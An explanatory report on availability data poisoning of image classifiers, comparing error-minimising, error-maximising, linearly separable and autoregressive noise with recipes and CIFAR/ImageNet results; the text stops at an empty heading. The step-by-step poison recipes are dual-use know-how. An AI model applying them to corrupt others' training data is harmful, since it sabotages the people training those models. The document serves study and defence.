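# Data poisoning that gives a perfect training fit and chance test accuracy, and the defences against it

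## What the attack is, and the terms needed to follow it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker may want the model to make one particular mistake or to fail on everything. The second kind is called an availability attack because it leaves the trainer without a usable model. Training appears to go well because the network fits the altered data almost perfectly, and the failure shows only on unaltered inputs.

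Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) give a clear example in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, using CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They changed every training image slightly, left the labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on the altered images. The network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered images and 6.25% of the clean test images. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images scores 94.56% on the same test, and random guessing would score 10%.

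### Loss, held-out data and chance

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs match the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each example equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. At p = 0.999 the loss is about 0.001. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has p = 0.1 and a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. So an average training loss of 0.001 means that the model assigns nearly all its probability to the given label for nearly every training example, but it doesn't measure how well the model classifies other examples.

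The trainer needs held-out data for that, meaning examples kept out of training. Accuracy on unaltered held-out examples is the clean test accuracy. If the trainer takes a validation set from the same poisoned files, those images may carry the same planted patterns as the training images, and a network that relies on the patterns will score well on them. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data and is absent from clean data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics. This is true of metrics computed on clean data, so a trainer who has none can't count on detecting the attack this way.

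Chance accuracy is the accuracy expected from random guessing. For K equally common classes it is 1/K, which gives 50% for two classes, 10% for CIFAR-10, and 0.1% for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

A model can have chance accuracy and still make confident predictions. Suppose a model puts 99.9% on a single class for every test image, splits the rest evenly over the other nine, and is right one time in ten. Its loss is about 0.001 on the images it gets right and ln 9,000, or about 9.1, on the rest, for an average of roughly 8.2. A model with uniform outputs has the same 10% accuracy but a loss of 2.30. Test loss therefore helps distinguish a model that has learned nothing from one that has learned something wrong.

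Scores below chance are further evidence of this. Random guessing on 10,000 test images would score within about 0.6 percentage points of 10% about 95% of the time, so 6.25% is much too low to be bad luck, and that network's errors are systematic.

### Why a perfect training fit proves so little

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, which destroys any relation between picture and label, and trained ordinary networks on the result. A small version of Inception, an image network, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% and 85.75%, so the two runs cannot be distinguished by final training accuracy alone.

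Other networks gave the same result. AlexNet, an older design, fitted 99.82% of the random labels and scored 9.86% on the test set, and two plain fully connected networks scored between 10% and 11%. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels from 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception fitted 95.20% of the labels and scored 0.11% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues tuned nothing for the random labels, including the learning-rate schedule, and training took longer only by a small constant factor, so a trainer watching the loss fall would have had little reason to worry. When they replaced the images with random noise, the networks fitted that too.

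Standard precautions against overfitting mostly failed to prevent this. The ImageNet model still fitted 91.18% of the random labels when trained with both dropout and weight decay, two common ways of restraining a network. The exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues give a simple theoretical reason to expect such results. They prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. They cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n is 50,000, d is 2,352, and 102,352 weights are enough. Their small Inception had about 1.6 million. The theorem concerns a particular two-layer design and does not show that training will find the right weights, but in their experiments it did.

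Shuffling the labels is therefore the simplest availability attack. An attacker can also shuffle only some of them. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share grew.

Random labelling is easy to detect by looking at the data, though. If labels are drawn at random from ten classes, about nine in ten are wrong, so a person who opens twenty images will find about eighteen mislabelled. The poisoner may also have no control over the labels. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or another outside method supplies the label.

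### Correct labels and small changes

The harder version, which NIST calls clean-label poisoning, leaves every label correct and alters only the inputs. To keep the changes inconspicuous, the poisoner works within a perturbation budget, a limit on how much any input value may change. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), each on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual budget is 8/255, which lets the poisoner raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the scale. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) treats changes of this size as imperceptible, based on earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model after its training. The figure is a convention, and a careful viewer may notice the changes more easily in some images than in others.

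Within the budget, the poisoner can add one change to all the images of a class (class-wise noise) or compute a separate change for each image (sample-wise noise). Either way the aim has a precise statement. Write δᵢ for the change to training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, L for the loss, and F(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ. The poisoner wants to

maximise over δ the expected value of L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) on clean data,

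where θ(δ) are the weights that minimise Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) on the training set.

The second line is the trainer's ordinary training run on the altered images, and the first is how much that training harms performance on clean ones. One optimisation sits inside the other, so evaluating each candidate change would in principle require training a network to the end and working out how the final weights depend on the change. This is infeasible for deep networks. Fowl and colleagues call the problem intractable, and practical attacks approximate it or avoid solving it.

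### Who does this, and what each side knows

One motive is sabotage, as when a rival or a criminal wants somebody's spam filter or malware detector to stop working. The other is protection, which is the starting point for most of the recent literature on deep networks. Huang and colleagues give the example of a person who posts a selfie and does not want a company to train a face-recognition system on it. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, describe an organisation that agrees to release data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. Fowl and colleagues add social media companies that want to keep the competitive advantage of their users' data. In that last case protection can be hard to distinguish from sabotage, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, warn that the same technique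 could be used for anti-competitive or malicious purposes.

The two motives have led to inconsistent terms. Huang and colleagues call the person who adds the noise the defender. Fowl and colleagues call that person the poisoner or attacker, and the person who trains on the data the victim. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), who review 187 works in *SoK*, call the data owner the defender and whoever trains without permission the adversary. "Defence" can therefore mean either the poison or a countermeasure to it, depending on the paper. This report uses two neutral terms: the poisoner is whoever alters the data, for whatever reason, and the trainer is whoever trains a model on it.

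The technique has several names. "Availability attack", "availability poisoning" and "indiscriminate poisoning" come from security research. "Unlearnable examples" and its variants "unlearnable data" and "unlearnability" come from work on protection. Huang and colleagues introduced the name "unlearnable examples". Machine unlearning, which removes information from a model after training, is a different technique.

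What the poisoner controls depends on the scenario. In the main experiments of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner can alter the whole training set but does not know the trainer's architecture, starting weights or training routine. In Huang and colleagues' version, the data owner can alter only their own part of the data, and cannot interfere with training or change the data again after releasing it. Many of that paper's experiments nonetheless alter the entire training set, as an extreme case. Since the poisoner cannot see the trainer's model, they usually compute the changes on a stand-in, called the surrogate model, and hope that the changes carry over to the trainer's model.

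The trainer chooses the network, its starting weights and the training procedure, and may transform the data first, but normally does not have the unaltered files. Timing still favours the trainer, because the poisoner acts only once, before release, while the trainer can use any method published afterwards. For example, a photograph poisoned in 2021 has to withstand the training methods of 2026.

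Zhang, Xia and colleagues define the owner's aim as a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the trained model's performance on clean test data is no higher than some small number τ. Ideally, this would hold for every learning algorithm, but they concede that the owner can usually estimate τ only by trying a finite set of models and algorithms. A report that a dataset is unlearnable therefore normally means that the networks tested did not learn from it.

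### How it differs from other poisoning

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice et al., 2017) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Among goals, it distinguishes availability violations, which stop a system from doing its normal job, from integrity violations, which let some malicious activity through while normal operation continues. It also distinguishes targeted attacks, aimed at particular inputs or users, from indiscriminate ones. The attack on CIFAR-10 described above is an indiscriminate availability violation.

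Targeted poisoning changes the model's prediction on a few inputs the poisoner chooses. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Both leave accuracy on ordinary data largely intact, because a visible drop would reveal the attack. Huang and colleagues reject backdoors for protecting data because the unauthorised model would still work.

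A good score on clean test data is strong evidence against a successful availability attack but almost no evidence against a backdoor.

### From support vector machines to deep networks

According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In a later attack on spam filters, the attacker sent spam containing many words from legitimate email, so that the retrained filter began to block real messages. Both were availability attacks and relied on detailed knowledge of the system.

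Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. A support vector machine is a widely used classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Their attack copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label, and then moves it step by step in the direction that most raises the error on a validation set, refitting the classifier after each step. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST benchmark. In the runs they show, adding a single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a label alone raised it much less. They used only 100 training images and report high variance between runs.

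This approach was difficult to apply to neural networks because the earlier method of computing the gradient did not extend to them. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues solved this by tracing the training run backwards, which avoids storing every step. They also extended poisoning to problems with more than two classes. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy in deep networks as slight, and Fowl and colleagues call the method ineffective against them.

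In 2019 researchers began altering every training example slightly instead of adding a few heavily altered points. Altering only a small fraction of the data does far less harm to a deep network.

*TensorClog* (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) alters the data to hamper training itself, and it raised the final training loss on CIFAR-10 by 300%. A trainer could notice the poor fit, so TensorClog is related to the attack but is not an instance of it. DeepConfuse, by Feng and colleagues, trains a second network to produce the noise. With a budget of about 8/255, it cut CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST it cut accuracy from 99.32% to 0.25%, but with a budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the pixel range, which is hard to call invisible.

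Two methods from 2021 brought CIFAR-10 accuracy closer to chance, and then below it. Huang and colleagues used error-minimising noise, which lowers the surrogate's loss on the correct label, and reached 19.93% with sample-wise noise on a ResNet-18. Fowl and colleagues instead used adversarial examples, whose noise is error-maximising. They also compared the methods on the same network and at the same budget, including an earlier one of their own that aligned the gradients of the poisoned data with those of a harmful objective.

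| Changes to the CIFAR-10 training images | Clean test accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog, Shen and colleagues | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse, Feng and colleagues | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise, Huang and colleagues | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples, Fowl and colleagues | 6.25% |

Fowl and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but their figures for DeepConfuse and error-minimising noise are within three percentage points of those reported by the methods' inventors, so they probably did not run weak versions of either. The random-noise row serves as a control. Random noise within the same budget, not designed to do harm, lowers the network's accuracy by about four points.

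## How poisons are computed with a surrogate model

The poisoner faces a two-level problem, choosing changes δ that maximise the loss on clean data after the trainer has minimised the loss on the altered data. To improve δ step by step, the poisoner needs to know how a small change in each pixel would alter the clean loss through its effect on the whole training run.

Training repeatedly updates the weights by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; δ), where η is the learning rate, and every update uses altered images. Fowl and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes over the data, which comes to about 39,000 updates with batches of 128 images, a common size. To find the exact gradient, the poisoner would have to differentiate back through all of these updates in a network with about 11 million weights. That would give a single step of improvement to δ, which has about 154 million entries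 (50,000 images of 3,072 values each). The poisoner would then have to train the network again and repeat the calculation for the next step. With simpler models, the poisoner can solve the inner problem exactly, and many of the early attacks did so.

The two-level problem has no definite answer, even with unlimited computing power, because many different sets of weights fit the same training data. The set that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the images, which the poisoner doesn't know. Practical methods therefore use a surrogate model and solve an easier problem. The two best-known methods don't use the clean loss. One adjusts the training images to lower the surrogate's loss on those same images, and the other adjusts them to raise it.

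### Why a change of 8/255 is enough

Both methods rely on projected gradient descent, or PGD. The poisoner passes an image through the surrogate, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and moves every value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. If a value has strayed further from the original than the perturbation budget allows, the poisoner clips it back to the limit, and then the cycle repeats. In symbols,

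x′ₜ₊₁ = Π(x′ₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ), y))),

where f is the surrogate, y is the correct label and Π is the clipping. A plus sign in place of the minus sign raises the loss instead. Because only the sign of the gradient counts, even pixel values with very little influence of their own move by the full amount.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a two-class linear model with output z = w·x + b, the logistic loss on an example of the positive class is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which falls as z rises. Adding δ to the image x adds w·δ to z. The poisoner increases z the most by moving each input value by the whole budget ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, z increases by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6.

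Suppose the output was 0.5 before the change, so the model gave the correct class a probability of about 62% and the loss was 0.47. The change raises the output to about 10.1 and lowers the loss to about 0.00004. If the poisoner instead reverses the sign of each pixel's change, the output falls to about −9.1 and the loss rises to about 9.1. Both versions keep every pixel's change within the budget.

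Random noise moves the output much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1 and the noise values are uniform between −8/255 and 8/255, the output typically moves by about 0.1, roughly a hundredth as far as the calculated change moves it. This fits the small drop in accuracy that random noise caused on CIFAR-10.

The example depends on the size of the weights. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the same change moves the output by only 0.96, and the loss falls to 0.21. Deep networks are also not linear, although Feng and colleagues suspect that they behave linearly enough for the noise to dominate the output in a similar way. To test this, they took a classifier trained on their poisoned CIFAR-10 images and gave it the noise alone. It predicted the right label for 78.57% of the training noise and 72.98% of the noise their method produced for test images.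 This shows that the classifier relied on the noise more than the images, as if w·δ mattered more than w·x in the linear model, but it could have done so without being close to linear.

### Error-minimising noise

An example whose loss is already near zero produces almost no gradient, so it hardly changes the weights. Huang and colleagues set out to put training examples in that state in advance. Their objective is

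min over θ of the average over the training set of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

with every entry of δ inside the budget. Adversarial training has the same form, except that its inner step maximises the loss. Here both steps push the same loss down, and the noise and the surrogate's weights adapt to each other. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate, a ResNet-18, for M = 10 steps on images with the current noise added.
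2. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through the whole training set, updating each image's noise with T = 20 PGD steps that lower the loss. Each step is a tenth of the budget, so 20 steps can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the altered training set. Stop if it is below λ = 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

Huang and colleagues deliberately keep M small. They say the surrogate should get far less training between noise updates than an ordinary model would. This is probably because a well-trained surrogate would already classify the pictures by their content, so its loss would be low even without the noise, and the PGD steps would have little left to reduce.

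For class-wise noise, all images of a class share one δ. The poisoner updates it on each image in turn, with a single PGD step (T = 1) so that it doesn't fit any one image too closely. The error threshold is looser, at 10%, and the poisoner computes the noise from a fifth of the training images, then applies it to all of them.

Each pair of results below gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on unpoisoned data, then of one trained on fully poisoned data. SVHN contains photographed house-number digits in ten classes, CIFAR-100 is a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet subset contains the first 100 ImageNet classes.

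| Dataset | Chance | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10% | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset | 1% | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

Only the SVHN models fell to chance. The network trained on sample-wise noise scored about twice chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly fifteen times chance on CIFAR-100, though neither model would be useful. For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255. They also used only a fifth of the images for sample-wise noise to save time, which explains the lower clean accuracy in that column.

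The noise worked better against some networks than others. With sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 reached 18.89% test accuracy and a DenseNet-121 reached 20.25%, but VGG-11, an older and plainer design, reached 29.00%. On SVHN, VGG-11 reached 35.91%, compared with 8.22% for the ResNet-18. Test accuracy after training on a poisoned dataset therefore depends a good deal on the network used.

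An attacker can compute class-wise noise without the images it will be added to. Huang and colleagues computed it on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, paired the classes by eye (hummingbird with bird, ox with deer), and added the noise to CIFAR-10. Three different networks trained on the result had test accuracies of around 10%. The noise can also work when it covers only part of the picture. A 16 × 16 patch at a random position, a quarter of the image, reduced accuracy to 19.19%, though an 8 × 8 patch left it at 87.23%.

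On CIFAR-10, computing class-wise noise takes about 10% of the time needed to train an ordinary model, and computing sample-wise noise takes about 60%. Huang and colleagues describe this as far less than training a model requires, which overstates the difference for sample-wise noise.

### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues simplified the problem further. They trained a surrogate on clean data, froze its weights θ*, and looked for the changes that raise its loss the most:

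max over δ of Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ).

This is the standard method for making an adversarial example, except that the poisoner applies it to training images and keeps their correct labels. The poisoner no longer has to simulate a training run while computing the noise. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained for 40 passes over the data, and the poisoner ran 250 PGD steps on each image. During these steps, the poisoner also applied random transformations like those used in training, so that the noise would survive them.

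Once the surrogate is fixed, the noise for one image doesn't depend on any other image. A social media company could therefore process uploads as they arrive, whereas sample-wise error-minimising noise requires the whole set at once. A typical CIFAR-10 run took about six hours on four graphics cards, including training the surrogate. However, the poisoner first needs a model trained on clean data.

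The class-targeted variant picks a wrong class for each label and lowers the surrogate's loss on that class:

min over δ of Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ)),

where g is a permutation of the labels that leaves none in place. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues moved each label three places along the list. Cat photographs got changes that made the surrogate classify them as frogs, and frog photographs got changes that made it classify them as trucks, while the published labels still read "cat" and "frog".

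| Noise and budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

These are clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18. On ImageNet the untargeted attack left more than half of the original accuracy intact, while the class-targeted one at half the budget almost destroyed it. Fowl and colleagues think the large number of classes is responsible. When the surrogate is free to make any mistake, the changes may push most images towards a small number of its thousand classes. A pattern that appears on images with hundreds of different labels doesn't help a network tell those labels apart, so training ignores it. A permutation gives every label its own target class, and the planted features then predict the label exactly.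 (Relabelling tests support the idea that the altered images really do carry features of the wrong class.)

The 6.25% figure for untargeted noise is close to a best case. Fowl and colleagues say in their appendix that this noise is sensitive to its random starting point, that some of their poisoned datasets did much less harm than others, and that the untargeted results they quote come from one of the more effective ones. This selection is fair, since a poisoner with the clean data could make it before release. The class-targeted figure of 7.25% is more reliable because they found that variant more stable.

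The choice of surrogate matters less. A ResNet-18 trained on data with noise computed on any of four other ordinary architectures reached between 9.71% and 18.53% test accuracy, but it reached 81.79% when the surrogate had been adversarially trained.

### Other ways around the training run

DeepConfuse, the method of Feng and colleagues, stays closer to the two-level problem. It produces noise with a network called the generator, whose final layer keeps the noise inside the budget. Feng and colleagues first train a classifier from scratch on the noisy images and record its weights at every step. Then, for each recorded step, they compute what the weights would be after one more update on the current noisy images, measure the loss of those weights on clean images, and adjust the generator to increase that loss. They repeat this cycle 500 times. The generator therefore learns from the effect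 of a single update, whereas an exact solution would account for the effect of thousands. When they tried alternating between updates to the two networks instead, neither converged.

According to Fowl and colleagues, the method takes five to seven days on one graphics card, even for simple datasets. The noise also ruined the test accuracy of a random forest and a support vector machine on MNIST, though neither is a neural network. Feng and colleagues could also choose which errors the classifier made, causing it to label 79.7% of MNIST test digits as the next digit up. The evidence on larger images is limited. Feng and colleagues tested the method on two ImageNet classes, bulbuls and jellyfish, with a noise budget of 0.1 and only 100 test images. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2% (chance is 50%), with a standard deviation of 11 points over ten runs.

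TensorClog, by Shen and colleagues, is designed to make the gradients vanish so that training stalls. It raised test error on CIFAR-10 by 272%, and the altered images scored 0.9905 on a similarity index where identical images score 1. Error-minimising noise also shrinks the gradients, but by making the loss small, whereas TensorClog leaves the loss high.

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replaced the training run with a formula. As a network grows wider, a first-order approximation around its starting weights describes its behaviour during training better and better. In the limit, training depends on the data only through the neural tangent kernel, K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which is the average over random starting weights of the product ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ∇f(xⱼ) and measures how far an update on one image changes the output on another. If the trainer minimises squared error, the network's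 average prediction on held-out images after training time t is

K_VD K_DD⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK_DD t)) Y,

where K_DD holds the kernel values between training images, K_VD those between held-out and training images, and Y the training labels. The poisoner can differentiate this expression directly with respect to the pixels and climb the held-out loss by projected gradient steps, without training any network. Nor does the method depend on the weights of one particular surrogate, which was its main attraction for attacking unknown models.

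The approximation assumes infinitely wide networks, while real ones have finite width, and K_DD has 2.5 billion entries for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Yuan and Wu reported that test accuracy fell from 99% to 15% on MNIST, from 92% to 33% on CIFAR-10 and from 99% to 72% on two-class ImageNet, so the attack was weakest on the largest images. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) concludes from earlier studies and its own experiments that error-minimising noise and DeepConfuse both do more damage.

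Other methods use the surrogate's internal representation of an image instead of its loss. The poisoner pushes that representation away from the original's, or pulls it towards that of a chosen target image. Pushing it away doesn't require labels. But changing the representation doesn't guarantee an effect on a classifier. Fang, Li and colleagues report in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* that a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with one such method, EntF, scored 94.65%, against 94.66% when trained on clean data. However, EntF was designed to work against adversarial training, which this experiment didn't use.

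Most of the work since 2021 has built on error-minimising noise. In their 2026 review, Zhang, Xia and colleagues list 29 error-minimising methods and 10 error-maximising ones. Many of the newer methods change the surrogate. Self-Ensemble Protection (2023) uses several checkpoints from one training run, Segue (2025) trains a generator, and Perturbation-Induced Linearization (2026) uses a linear classifier for speed, much like the model in the worked example. Others produce noise that still works against adversarial training. Researchers have also applied error-minimising noise to text, speech, music and video, but have mostly used error-maximising noise on images.

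### The disagreement over error-maximising noise

Huang and colleagues also tested error-maximising noise and reported that the sample-wise form did not stop a network from learning CIFAR-10. They gave this as a reason to try error-minimising noise instead. Fowl and colleagues later reduced test accuracy to 6.25% with sample-wise error-maximising noise, using the same dataset, the same type of network and the same budget of 8/255.

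Huang and colleagues gave two reasons to expect error-maximising noise to fail. They cited work on adversarial training to argue that networks can cope with it. But Fowl and colleagues point out that adversarial training keeps computing fresh noise, so the network never gets a stable pattern to rely on. Poisoned images keep the same noise throughout training. Huang and colleagues also argued that separate noise for each image has no explicit correlation with the label. That holds for random noise, but noise from a trained surrogate can push the images of one class towards the same wrong class, which unintentionally ties the noise to the label. Their own class-wise test also suggests that noise tied to the label can reduce accuracy. When all the images of a class shared one error-maximising change, clean accuracy never rose above about 50% and fell later in training.

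The most obvious difference between the two set-ups is the number of PGD steps. Huang and colleagues used 20, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 9.87% with noise from 100 steps and 16.53% with noise from 50. With the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, the network still reached 76.35%. Noise from 20 steps could plausibly give any accuracy between 16.53% and 76.35%, so the step count may explain much of the gap between the two papers' results. It is less likely to explain all of the gap, because Huang and colleagues describe the network as robust to the noise, and the results for 50 and 100 steps don't suggest that the noise suddenly loses its effect just below 50.

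The random starting point is another possible explanation, because Fowl and colleagues' untargeted datasets varied a lot and they reported a good one. The random transformations they applied during the PGD steps are a poor explanation, since leaving them out and using a slightly different optimiser only raised accuracy from 6.17% to 6.96%. The training schedules also differed, with 60 passes in one and 100 in the other.

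Fang and colleagues later tested the main methods under the same conditions, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ordinary training. They were promoting their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour one older method over another.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 76.27% | 80.66% |
| Error-minimising | 13.20% | 1.60% | 1.26% |
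| Neural tangent | 16.27% | 3.22% | 8.42% |
| Error-maximising | 22.51% | 13.75% | 9.10% |

These results support Fowl and colleagues' view that error-maximising noise works as a poison, since it plainly stops a network from learning much that is useful on clean images. They don't support the claim that it is the stronger poison, because error-minimising noise did more damage on all three datasets, the reverse of the order that Fowl and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Implementation evidently matters a great deal, since the neural tangent attack did twice as well here on CIFAR-10 as its inventors had reported, and the 1.60% for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-100 is far below the 14.81% that Huang and colleagues got from their sample-wise version.

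None of this establishes why Huang and colleagues' test failed. Finding the cause would require rerunning it with the same surrogate and training schedule, changing only the number of PGD steps and repeating each setting from several random starting points. Neither Fowl and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues report such a test.

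## How poisons are made from fixed patterns, without a surrogate model

A poisoner doesn't need a surrogate model, gradients or any optimisation. Huang and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. When all images in a class shared one noise pattern, a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy collapsed after about the fifteenth pass over the data, but the network still learned to classify clean images when each training image had its own noise. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual clean test accuracy at about 10%, which is chance, for shared noise and about 90% for separate noise.

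The noise is equally strong in both cases. But if all the ship photographs share a pattern that no other photograph has, the network can identify them from that pattern alone.

Random class-wise noise is unreliable. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried Gaussian noise of about the same overall size, clean accuracy was 9.96% for a DenseNet, 18.45% for a ResNet-18, 81.98% for a VGG-19 and 86.89% for an EfficientNet. With noise half as strong, the ResNet-18 reached 93.76%. A trainer can also estimate the pattern by averaging the images of a class, or stop training before the network relies on it. Later methods keep the link between pattern and label but use patterns that networks learn more reliably.

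### Linearly separable patches

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, suspected that noise can ruin a model as long as a linear classifier can tell one class's noise from another's. To test this, they built noise with that property and no connection to the pictures. For a 32 × 32 image, the recipe is:

1. Assign each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional cube.
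2. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner. With a large enough cube, a flat boundary separates the points of any two classes.
3. Arrange the point's 25 coordinates in a 5 × 5 grid and repeat each over an 8 × 8 block of pixels.
4. Crop the resulting 40 × 40 pattern to 32 × 32, scale it down and add it to the image.

The budget limits the ℓ2 norm of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, Yu and colleagues allow √d × 6/255, where d is the number of values in the image, or about 1.30 for CIFAR-10. Changing every value by 6/255 would use the whole budget, but some values can change by more if others change by less.

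A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data scored 13.54% on clean CIFAR-10 images, a DenseNet-121 scored 10.6% and a VGG-11 scored 28.3%. On the first 100 ImageNet classes, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%.

The poison failed without the blocks. When Yu and colleagues instead generated a separate value for every pixel and trained with the usual random cropping and flipping, test accuracy stayed high. They suggest that blocks work because neighbouring pixels in natural images are also similar. Cropping may also matter, because shifting an image by a few pixels leaves most of each 8 × 8 block in place but completely misaligns per-pixel noise.

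### Autoregressive noise

The noise designed by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looks complicated but follows a simple rule. In an autoregressive process, each value is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones:

xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ + … + βₚxₜ₋ₚ.

The general form also has a random term, which they set to zero. They apply the rule inside a 3 × 3 window, where the first eight values determine the ninth. Each class has three sets of eight coefficients, one per colour channel.

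To make the noise for an image, the poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides the window from left to right and top to bottom, computing its lower-right value at each step. The poisoner then crops off the starting rows and columns and scales the rest to an ℓ2 norm of 1. Each image gets different noise because the starting numbers differ, but the same rule generates the noise for every image in a class.

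A convolution filter can detect that rule exactly. The filter below uses a published set of coefficients, with −1 in the last position. The first eight noise values are arbitrary.

| | Noise in the window | Matching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, −1, 1 | 0.1585, 0.2663, 0.1764 |
| Middle row | 0, 3, −2 | 0.0031, −0.0237, 0.3464 |
| Bottom row | 1, 4, x | 0.0140, 0.0590, −1 |

The rule gives the missing value:

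x = 2(0.1585) − 1(0.2663) + 1(0.1764) + 0(0.0031) + 3(−0.0237) − 2(0.3464) + 1(0.0140) + 4(0.0590) = −0.2868.

The filter multiplies each noise value in the window by the number in the same position and adds the products. The first eight products add up to −0.2868, and the ninth is (−1)(−0.2868) = 0.2868, so the total is zero. The total is also zero wherever else the window falls. The corresponding filter for another class gives about 2.36 on this window.

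Multiplying the noise by a constant leaves the filter's output at zero, so the filter detects faint noise as easily as strong noise. In a poisoned photograph, the picture also contributes to the output. But the eight coefficients sum to 1, so a flat area of the picture, where all nine values are equal, contributes nothing.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used these filters to build a three-layer network, setting every weight by hand instead of training it. The network assigned 50,000 samples of pure noise to the right classes. They took this as a sign that ordinary networks would learn the noise quickly.

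A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached 11.75% test accuracy. Six other architectures ranged from 9.24% for GoogLeNet to 19.66% for a vision transformer. The transformer result surprised the researchers because they had designed the noise with convolutions in mind. Halving the noise raised the ResNet-18's accuracy only to 14.28%. The same ten sets of rules also worked on two other ten-class datasets, with accuracies of 6.77% on SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10, which has larger photographs.

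The poisoner finds the coefficients by random search, drawing eight numbers, scaling them to sum to 1, and discarding them if the noise they produce grows without limit or is too similar to an earlier class's noise. Finding coefficients for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor, but a poisoner can reuse them indefinitely.

### The one-pixel shortcut

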